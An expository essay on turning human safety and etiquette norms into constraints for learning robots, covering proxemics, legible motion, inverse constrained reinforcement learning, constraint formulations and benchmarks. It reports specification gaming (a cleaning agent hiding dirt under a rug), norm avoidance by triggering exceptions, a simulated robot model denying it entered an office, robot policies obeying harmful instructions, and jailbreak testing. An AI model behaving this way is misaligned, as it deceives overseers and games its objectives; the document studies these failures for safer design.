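The anthropologist Edward Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), described zones around a person. Intimate distance extends to about 45 centimetres and personal distance to about 1.2 metres, with wider zones for business and public occasions. A designer can turn these into a penalty that rises as the robot gets closer. But if two people are talking three metres apart, a robot that passes midway between them interrupts them even though it stays 1.5 metres from each, outside both personal zones. The constraint therefore has to depend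 on whether people are together and which way they face, and the robot has to detect both.

Right of way is harder, because people settle it as they walk. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, sent a robot through a busy university cafeteria and recorded 488 runs with several planning programs. Some programs predicted each diner's path as if the robot weren't there, while others assumed that people and the robot would make room for each other. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the best cooperative program did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A non-cooperative program behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. A simpler program that only reacted to nearby obstacles was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

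The study is good evidence that a robot needs to expect people to cooperate, since one that doesn't may find no safe path and stop altogether. It is weaker evidence about whether the robot was polite, because a diner who steps aside with a full tray also helps make the crossing safe and quick. An agent rewarded for speed could learn to exploit that courtesy. Researchers testing social navigation should therefore also record how far people had to deviate, and ask them what they thought.

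### Movement that people can read

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Efficient motion minimises some quantity, such as path length. People usually expect efficiency, so efficient motion is often predictable, but it can be illegible.

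Their mathematical model assumes that the observer also expects efficiency and reasons backwards from the movement. After the robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$ along a path $\xi$, the probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. A goal gains probability if the path so far makes sense as a way of reaching it. The legibility of a whole movement of duration $T$ towards its true goal $G^*$ is then a weighted average,

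$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t,$$

in which early moments count most, because an early clue gives a person more time to react.

Suppose a gripper is reaching for one of two cups that stand 20 centimetres apart, 60 centimetres in front of it, and the formula counts each 2 centimetres of path as one unit. When the gripper is a third of the way along a straight line to the right-hand cup, the formula gives the observer 69% confidence that it is heading for that cup. If the gripper swings out to the right and is 12 centimetres off centre at the same stage, confidence rises to 94%. The detour adds about 2.5 centimetres to the 61-centimetre path.

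Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a real robot in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot arm and had to work out which cup it was reaching for. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion, and motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions harmed coordination. Because the study used a small sample and one table-top task, the size of the effect in a factory is unknown, but the direction is plausible.

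If the robot exaggerates a movement too much to make it legible, the movement stops looking like a reach for anything, so a designer has to limit the detour. The formula also assumes that the observer knows the possible goals. A visitor who has never seen the two cups learns nothing from the swing to the right, and if the visitor is standing on that side, the robot appears to be reaching for them.

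### Objects and local custom

An ordinary motion planner treats a knife and a sponge of the same shape as the same thing. People don't. They expect a robot to keep a blade pointed away from faces, to hold a full cup level, and not to put a wet cloth on a power strip. Roboticists call this semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and what they do. It is hard to specify because the list has no end. A hot cup of coffee is fine for an adult and wrong for a child, to borrow an example from Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*

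Customs vary even more. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, asked 8,943 people in 42 countries to mark on a drawing how close someone could comfortably come. For a stranger, the average ranged from about 0.75 metres in Argentina to well over a metre in Romania. The drawing showed people, so the figures can't be used directly as settings for robots, but they suggest that robots shouldn't keep the same distance in every country. Other customs are specific to a single building, such as which side of the corridor people use or whose office nobody enters without knocking.

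### Writing the rules down

The oldest way to get constraints is to ask people and write down their answers. Designers interview the people who will meet the robot, watch where they walk, and draft rules such as "do not pass between two people who face each other". Programmers then translate the rules into logical notation or code. The method needs little data, and anyone can read the result and object to it.

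Explicit norms typically fail when a situation calls for an exception nobody thought of. A robot that normally shouldn't pass between two people talking should certainly do so if it is blocking the exit during a fire drill. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls methods that begin from explicit norms "top-down" and argues that they are transparent but struggle in large environments where the result of an action is uncertain. His own system combines explicit norms with learning. A reinforcement learning agent learns the task, while a separate reasoning program decides whether a norm applies in the current context. That program can handle reasons that suspend a norm and further reasons that restore it. Writing all of these reasons by hand doesn't scale, so he also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

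Exceptions create another problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. Suppose the rule about conversations lapses when the battery is nearly empty, so that the robot can reach its charger. An agent that maximises reward may learn to let the battery run down, because it is then allowed to take the shortcut. It breaks no rule, but it behaves as if the rule didn't exist. Any exception that the agent can trigger itself has this problem, so designers should tie exceptions to events outside its control, such as a fire alarm.

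### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People often follow norms that they would struggle to state. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to recover such norms from recordings of people's behaviour. The designers know the reward, for example quick delivery, and assume that the people recorded were pursuing it too. Wherever those people passed up a route with a higher reward, the algorithm infers that a constraint ruled it out.

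Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2021) gave the method a widely used form in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Let $D$ be the set of recorded paths, $r(\tau)$ the total reward of a path $\tau$, and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ a learned function that is close to 1 for permitted paths and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recordings as probable as possible:

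$$\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D} \log \frac{e^{r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{\tau} e^{r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau).$$

The sum $Z_\theta$ runs over all possible paths. Forbidding a high-reward path that nobody took shrinks $Z_\theta$ and makes the recordings more probable, whereas forbidding a path that someone took makes them less probable. The algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current guess at the constraints and tightening the constraints wherever that policy goes and people don't. An added penalty discourages the algorithm from forbidding more than the recordings require.

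Suppose a porter walks 12 metres around two people talking when the straight route is 10, and each metre reduces the reward by one unit. With no constraint, this model gives the detour a 12% chance, so a single detour is weak evidence of a constraint. Three detours in a row would have a chance of about 0.2%, which makes a constraint the better explanation. Inferring constraints this way therefore requires recordings, preferably many, of people who could have taken the shortcut and didn't. It also requires a simulator in which to keep retraining the policy.

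The method typically fails by finding the wrong constraint. If the algorithm is given only positions on the floor, it will forbid the patch where people were talking, and the robot will keep avoiding that patch after the conversation ends. If the porter went around a wet floor that no camera recorded, the algorithm will infer a norm that doesn't exist to explain the detour. And if nobody in the recordings carried a knife, the data contain nothing about knives, so the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the data can be much smaller than the set people hold.

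### Comparing clips and giving reasons

Designers can also show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of inferring norms from what people do. The usual version of this method doesn't record why. A person who prefers clip A because the robot was faster gives the same answer as one who prefers it because clip B ended in a collision. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also records the reason and does all of its learning away from the real system.

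Their procedure starts by training a neural network on recordings of past driving to predict the next camera image, which gives a rough simulator called a world model. A person then drives inside that simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. Next, the person watches pairs of short clips from these drives, marks each clip as safe or unsafe, and says which is better only if both are safe. The answers are used to train a reward model. Finally, the agent chooses its actions by simulating many possible sequences, executing the start of the best one, and planning again.

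The reason enters through a label $\mu$, which tells the reward model how strongly to favour the first clip. If only the first is safe, $\mu = 1$. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, $\mu = 0.75$. Indifference, or two unsafe clips, gives 0.5, and the values for the second clip mirror these. The model turns the total predicted rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$ of the two clips into a probability that a person prefers the first,

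$$p = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}},$$

and training pushes $p$ towards $\mu$. For a single pair, the best fit is $R_0 - R_1 = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$. With $\mu = 0.75$, that difference is about 1.1, but with $\mu = 1$ no finite difference is large enough. An ordinary preference therefore has a ceiling and a safety judgement has none.

Kazantzidis and colleagues used a car-racing video game in which driving on the grass represented danger. The person took about 66 minutes to answer 500 queries with reasons, only a few minutes longer than without them. Over 10 test drives, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, but it covered less track than the best of them. The car's driving suffered little when the team falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but it broke down when more than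 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that reasons make the reward model prioritise safety. The proof shows only that the safety answers have a stronger effect on training, and the result is still a reward, which an agent can trade against other rewards. The balance is also sensitive to small changes. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars as well as grass, the car left the road less and hit other cars more when the team lowered the weight on collisions from 1 to 0.98. By the formula above, that change caps a previously unlimited difference at 3.9.

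The single-reason version also labels two unsafe clips as equally bad, so the agent can't learn that brushing a sleeve is better than knocking someone over. Nobody has yet tried the method on a physical robot. It needs recordings that include past or staged failures, and in a corridor somebody would have to stage a robot barging through conversations. The car also drove much worse when the team changed the colours of both the grass and the road, so repainting a factory floor might cause similar problems.

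### Letting a model judge the scene

Large language and vision models have learned much common sense about knives, toddlers and hot drinks, so designers can show one a scene and ask whether a proposed action is acceptable. This requires almost no data of the designers' own except test cases. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark to test such judgements. It compares a model's judgement with people's, with and without a constitution (a written set of rules) in the prompt, and examines the trade-off between specific and universal rules.

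Jindal and colleagues describe ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that starts from American hospital reports of injuries. A language model turns each report into a short scenario and a possible action, and five people rate the danger. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her at once. The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that come with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms.

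The leading models of September 2025 correctly named the likely injury 92.3% of the time in text. They did worse at judging what an action would do, where the top score was 74%, and in video, where two of the three scored 27 and 40 points lower. When asked to point to objects that fit the robot's limits, models violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These models are now several generations old, so the pattern is more useful than the scores. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 images with worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for each violation. The resulting model committed fewer violations than any other they tested.

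Google DeepMind has extended the benchmark twice since. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by issuing commands to other software. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is uncertain. The latest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and tests whether someone can persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

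A model that gives good written answers may still behave badly when it controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always fine. In simulation, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The larger Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They attribute much of the gap between written answers and behaviour to models misunderstanding their surroundings, so improving a written rule about knives wouldn't close it.

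Tests with real robot arms have produced similar results. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI policies controlled two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous instructions. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*). *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the policies explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one policy on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that policy refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of policy and task produced two refusals in total.

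Speed is a weakness too. In the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, the best model's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 37 centimetres in that time. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that a newer model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. The restart deaths described earlier show why a vision model should not be the only check that an area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats semantic safety as one of several layers of protection, none of them perfect. Such a model is probably more useful before deployment, when it has time to go through thousands of scenes and propose constraints for people to check.

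These benchmarks also cover less than readers might assume. ASIMOV-2.0 is based on injury reports, so it tests for physical dangers, such as a knife held near someone's face, but not for behaviour such as interrupting a conversation.

### Whose expectations count

All four methods need somebody's judgement, and people disagree. An employer may want the delivery robot to take the shortest route, a worker at a bench may want it never to approach from behind, and a visitor may want it to stop and wait. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines a care home where a resident asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty", while the staff who would be held responsible for a scald might prefer it lukewarm.

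Researchers often remove such disagreement before it reaches the agent. Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their raters had low consensus. This is reasonable for a test that needs right answers, but a high score then shows agreement with people only on questions where people agree with each other. When one person labels the data, the robot learns that person's tolerance for borderline behaviour. In the car-racing study, a second person labelled the same clips. Excluding skipped queries, the two labellers disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The second person treated most borderline cases at the road's edge as safe, and the car trained on those labels drove slightly closer to the edge.

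Pooling many people's answers can hide an important objection. Suppose nine workers out of ten don't mind a robot approaching from behind, but the tenth is deaf and can't hear it coming. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will learn that approaching from behind is fine. The tenth worker's objection is about safety and the others' indifference is only about convenience, but their answers are counted equally. If designers also ask for reasons, they can give one well-founded safety objection more weight than the indifference of the other nine.

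Alcaraz builds on an architecture called Jiminy, in which stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law each contribute norms and arguments, and a program works out which arguments survive the others' objections. This makes the reason for each decision traceable, but someone still has to choose the stakeholders and decide how to settle ties. In practice that will usually be the employer or the manufacturer. Passers-by are the least likely to be included. They gain nothing from a faster delivery, which is a good argument for giving them right of way by default. Workers have a claim to more than a default, because they meet the robot all day and can't simply choose another corridor. The employer can reasonably set the pace of work within the resulting limits.

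### Fixed rules or learned norms

A worker can read a fixed rule, rely on it and complain when the robot breaks it. A learned norm can follow local custom and cover cases that a committee would not have listed, but it is hard to inspect. Alcaraz objects to purely learned methods because nobody can say with confidence which norms an agent trained this way has learned or which it will favour when they conflict.

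Learned norms can also become biased in the robot's favour. People who work beside a pushy robot learn to get out of its way, so if engineers later infer norms from recordings of those people, it will seem that nobody minds. Recordings from before the robot arrived avoid this problem, but they don't show how people want a robot to behave, which may differ from what they want from a colleague.

Designers can sensibly fix the rules where a mistake would be serious and the rule is easy to state, and let the agent learn the rest, provided that learning can only make it more careful. The delivery robot would carry blades in a sheath and stop for anyone who steps in front of it, whatever it has learned. It could learn from people which side of the corridor to use and how much room to leave when passing people who are talking, but not that the people at one bench don't mind an unsheathed knife.

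## Writing a requirement in a form a learning algorithm can use

Someone has to translate each requirement into mathematics before a learning algorithm can use it, and different translations of the same requirement permit quite different behaviour. For example, Mulkana and colleagues set a limit of 50 newtons on how hard their handover robot may press on the hand. They state the limit as a condition the robot must satisfy at contact, but they train the agent with a reward term for contact force, which is a weaker requirement. On the real arm, with a safety filter also running, the forces stayed below 10 newtons, so the weaker requirement caused no problem there.

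### Five versions of one limit

Let $f_t$ be the force on the hand at step $t$, and let the cost $c_t$ be 1 if $f_t > 50$ and 0 otherwise. The simplest version is a penalty. The designer subtracts a weight $\lambda$ from the reward at each violation, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right].$$

This permits any number of violations, as long as each gains more reward than it loses.

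A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost separate from the reward. It adds to the ordinary Markov decision process a cost function, a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for costs and a cost budget $d$, and the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular forms, because a cost has the same structure as a reward, so much of the existing theory carries over. It permits violations as long as their average cost stays within $d$. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each handover that breaks the limit and 0 to the others, the budget $d$ is the permitted violation rate. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy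 Optimization*, recommend such costs because people can interpret the budget directly.

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a handover of $T$ steps:

$$P(f_t > 50 \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

It permits a share $\delta$ of handovers to break the limit, by any amount and for any length of time.

A hard limit requires $P(f_t \le 50) = 1$ at every step. No policy can meet it if someone swings a hand into the gripper, so it makes more sense to put the hard limit on something the robot controls, such as its speed. For the same arm and stiffness, the contact formulas given earlier convert 50 newtons to a speed of about 0.25 m/s against a free hand and 0.09 m/s against a clamped one.

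The last version uses signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measured quantities over time. As *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) explains, it combines conditions of the form "this quantity is at least zero" with two operators. $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ means "at all times between $a$ and $b$", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some time between $a$ and $b$". The force limit becomes

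$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(50 - f(t) \ge 0),$$

which is the hard limit in different notation. The notation becomes useful when the designer adds a second condition:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(50 - f(t) \ge 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,8]}\,(h(t) \ge 0),$$

where $h$ is positive once the gripper holds the object. The robot now has to take the object within eight seconds. Without that condition, a robot that never moves would satisfy the force limit perfectly. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use the same logic for requirements such as recharging periodically or visiting a region within a time window. The designer still has to decide whether the formula must hold every time or only with some probability.

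All five versions also depend on how often the system measures the force. At 50 readings a second, a peak that lasts 10 milliseconds can fall between two readings.

### What "one per cent" permits

Suppose the robot does 1,000 handovers a day and the designers set a budget of 0.01 violations per handover. The robot can then press too hard up to ten times a day and still meet the requirement. That might be tolerable if each violation is a clumsy nudge, but not if each one crushes a finger.

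Small changes in wording greatly alter the figure. In the table, each handover lasts 150 steps, and any violation occurs only in the last step, when the gripper reaches the hand.

| Requirement | Handovers above 50 N permitted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | No fixed number |
| Force within the limit for 99% of time steps | 1,000 |
| Average discounted cost of at most 0.01 per handover, $\gamma_c = 0.99$ | 45 on average |
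| Average undiscounted cost of at most 0.01 per handover | 10 on average |
| Probability of violation of at most 0.01 per handover | 10 on average |
| Probability of violation of at most 0.01 per day | None, on 99 days in 100 |
| Hard limit | None |

The figure is 1,000 because the robot can press too hard for one step in every 150-step handover, or 0.7% of the time, and still be "safe" for 99% of steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with a time average of this kind and notes that meeting the average is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

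The figure of 45 comes from discounting. By step 150, a cost counts for only 22% of its full value, so the budget allows more than four times as many violations. It is therefore risky for designers to reuse the reward's discount factor for costs, at least in tasks where the contact happens at the end.

In the table, the undiscounted budget and the chance constraint permit the same number only because each bad handover contains a single violation. In general, the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations:

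$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}].$$

A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%, but the reverse doesn't hold. A robot that squeezes for all 150 steps in 1% of handovers satisfies the chance constraint, but its average cost is 1.5, 150 times the budget.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used this relation to train a humanoid robot and a drone. Training with the probability form tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse, so they used a budget tight enough to imply the probability they wanted. The implication is exact only without discounting. Designers can sensibly do the same, stating the requirement as a probability that a safety committee can discuss and giving the algorithm the stricter budget.

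If the force in a handover should not exceed 50 newtons, counting violations treats 51 newtons and 200 newtons alike. Limiting the average excess force distinguishes them, but an average excess of 1 newton permits either 51 newtons in every handover or 150 newtons in one handover out of a hundred. A hard limit on dangerous forces, with a budget for smaller violations, avoids both problems.

The average is also taken across people. Suppose 20 workers each take part in 50 handovers a day, and all ten violations fall on one worker whose hand shakes. The robot presses too hard on that worker in a fifth of their handovers and still stays within its budget. A separate budget for each person would prevent this, provided the designers know who is at risk before the robot starts work.

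### Ignoring the limit or refusing the job

Penalties remain popular because any standard algorithm can use them, but choosing their weight is hard. Suppose the agent can learn three policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per handover and breaks the force limit in 2% of them. The careful one earns 6 and breaks the limit in 1%. The third refuses every handover, so it earns nothing and never breaks the limit. The designers will accept 1%, so they want the careful policy. The table shows each policy's average reward after the penalty.

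| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Fast | Careful | Refuse | Policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Fast |
| 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Careful |
| 700 | −4 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |

With a weight of 300, the agent acts as if there were no limit, and with 700 it does not do the task. Only weights between 400 and 600 give the careful policy. To calculate that range, the designers would need to know the rewards and violation rates of policies the agent has not yet learned.

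Safer equipment can also eliminate the range of penalty weights at which the agent chooses the careful policy. Suppose a padded gripper lowers the fast policy's violation rate to 1.5% and leaves the careful policy's at 1%. The agent then chooses the fast policy at any weight below about 667 and refuses at any weight above it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that if the objective and the constraint are both convex, a penalty reproduces the constrained optimum when its weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, which is the reward the agent would gain per unit of loosening the limit. Without convexity, there may be no such weight. For example, they minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while requiring $\sin x \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The constrained optimum is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Any penalty weight below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$,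 which violates the limit, and any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which stays further within the limit than required and makes the objective worse.

The handover example works the same way. On a graph of reward against violation rate, the straight line from refusing to the fast policy passes through a reward of 5 at a rate of 1% with the original gripper, and the careful policy lies above it, at 6. With the padded gripper, the line passes through 6.7 and the careful policy lies below it, so no fixed weight can select the careful policy.

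Under the cost budget, an agent with the padded gripper that may act at random does best by serving two-thirds of requests fast and refusing the rest, which earns 6.7 at a violation rate of exactly 1%. People at the bench would not consider this careful, so designers who want steady behaviour have to require it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where random choice is reasonable. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible between them. It can do this perfectly by picking at random between its two available moves, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to.

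Other results allow a wider range of penalty factors, but choosing one is still difficult. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a penalty method that is equivalent to the constrained problem for any factor above the largest Lagrange multiplier. But that multiplier is part of the constrained problem's solution, so it isn't known beforehand, and an excessively large factor can keep the agent from learning anything else it should.

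In practice, people look for the right penalty weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a penalty that removed about half of a neural network's parameters. Mestres and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method on a squatting humanoid, but the right weight depended heavily on the task. With the drone, larger penalties made training unstable. The right penalty also depends on the agent's skill. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a collision penalty suited to a good driver can teach a beginner to stay parked.

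Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits allow more accountability than penalty weights. Raising a limit from 50 to 60 newtons is a visible decision that a safety officer can question. Lowering a penalty weight from 500 to 300 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They still accept penalties for soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

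Even a perfect weight won't help if the formula measures something other than what the designers care about. An agent can then earn its reward as written without doing what the designers intended, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) deliberately set up a small example of specification gaming. A cleaning agent worked on a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It could move, vacuum up one piece at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. Its reward came from a cheap sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty, so a covered cell scored as well as a clean one. A separate score, which the agent never received, counted the pieces that reached the bin.

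After 500 training episodes, the agent reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24. It had covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or still holding a piece at the end. That agent also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces.

The study shows clearly that an agent will take a shortcut if the reward allows one, but it is much weaker evidence for the remedy. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the deliveries. Osei says that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but its reported cost of 1, with nothing covered, means that it ended the episode holding a piece. Both agents worked on one fixed layout. Most importantly, the designer already knew both ways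 of cheating and penalised exactly those, whereas the problem on a factory floor is the ways the designer doesn't know about.

The handover robot has a similar gap. Mulkana and colleagues measured contact with the arm's own force sensor. If such a sensor sits at the wrist, it registers the gripper pressing on a palm but not the robot's elbow pressing on a shoulder. An agent whose cost depends only on that reading would not be penalised for pressing its elbow on someone, though nobody has reported this robot doing so.

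### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Some requirements concern order and circumstances more than amounts. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, imagine a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly describes the robot's mission. But on most days, breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let the person linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas express these norms in a formula, separate from the reward, that the policy must satisfy.

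The formula comes from deontic logic, the logic of what an agent must, may and must not do. In this logic, $\mathbf{O}p$ means "$p$ is obligatory", $\mathbf{F}p$ means "$p$ is forbidden" and $\mathbf{P}p$ means "$p$ is permitted". (This $\mathbf{F}$ is unrelated to the "at some time" operator.) *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) explains that forbidding something is the same as making its opposite obligatory. An explicit permission overrides a prohibition, so a designer could forbid the robot to touch anyone but permit it to touch an open palm that someone is holding out.

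Makarova and Abbas write an obligation as $\otimes[\alpha\; cstit\colon \phi]$, which reads "agent $\alpha$ ought to see to it that $\phi$ holds". The content $\phi$ can include a probability. For the handover it could be

$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,(f \le 50 \;\; \mathcal{U} \;\; \text{object taken}),$$

meaning that, with probability at least 0.99, the force stays within the limit until the robot has the object. The "until" operator $\mathcal{U}$ also requires the robot to take the object eventually, so refusing the task breaks the obligation.

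Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and, in its basic form, changes an action only if the formula still holds and the reward rises. It stops when no single change helps, so it may miss the best policy. The tests used two models, one with four states and one with six. With some random exploration added, at most 42 of 100 runs on the larger model found the best policy for an "until" formula. The method also needs the transition probabilities, and nobody knows these for the movements of a human hand. The tested formulas only required reaching some states and avoiding others. None contained a permission or an exception, so the tests did not cover rules like the breakfast rules.

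Still, the logic has advantages over a cost budget. An ordinary cost depends on the current state and action, so it can't penalise giving medication before breakfast unless the state records whether the person has eaten. A designer can add that record by hand for one rule, but would be likely to make mistakes doing this for dozens of rules with exceptions.

Logic can also specify what should happen after a violation. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 1 for each handover that goes over 50 newtons. Once the robot has pressed too hard, it gets no further penalty for continuing to press. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) describes "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which take effect when an agent has broken another obligation. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) writes each obligation as a trigger, a condition that discharges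 it and a time limit. Using both ideas, the designer could require the robot to release the hand within 0.2 seconds if the force exceeds 50 newtons.

When norms conflict, someone has to rank them. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, considers a delivery robot on a narrow bridge, with one person in its way and another drowning below. The design treats "do not push anyone off" as a constraint and "rescue the drowning person" as a task to learn, with a priority order for cases where the robot can't do both. Dargasz thinks the robot would arguably be right to push one person in to save the other. Many people would disagree, and the design can implement either ranking. For a factory robot, limits on injuring people should rank above every task.

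### Choosing a form and checking it

The stricter forms usually cost some reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, so the choice depends on how much harm a violation does.

| Requirement | Suitable form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injury limits | Hard limit at every step, plus a rule for what to do after contact | Approach an open palm at no more than 0.25 m/s, and release within 0.2 s if the force exceeds 50 N |
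| Wear | Undiscounted cost budget over a service interval | At most 200 engine starts a month |
| Comfort | Cost budget for each person, or a penalty for minor preferences | At most one abrupt stop per person per day |
| Etiquette | Temporal or deontic rule with exceptions, ranked below injury limits | Don't pass between people who are talking, except during an alarm |

A budget suits wear because the total matters more than any single event. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the similar example of an electric car that may use its energy however it likes, provided the battery lasts to the next charging station. If the robot must never exceed its wear budget, designers can add the remaining allowance to the state. Wachi and colleagues prove that the limit on the total then becomes a limit at each step, because no step may add more wear than the remaining allowance.

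Designers can find many faults in a specification before any training. They can start by checking whether a robot that does nothing would satisfy every constraint. If it would, the specification needs a task requirement, or enough reward for the task that doing it scores higher than doing nothing.

Next they can check how the reward function scores two sequences of events when everyone agrees which is better. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. They also calculated the crash rate above which each function favoured staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. In the handover example, a reward of 6 and a weight of 500 make work worthwhile up to a violation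 rate of 1.2%, or 12 a day. The weight is wrong if the people at the bench find that rate unacceptable.

Designers can find omissions by naming, for each hazard on the list, the constraint that covers it and the sensor that measures it. This check would show that the robot's elbow has no sensor assigned to it.

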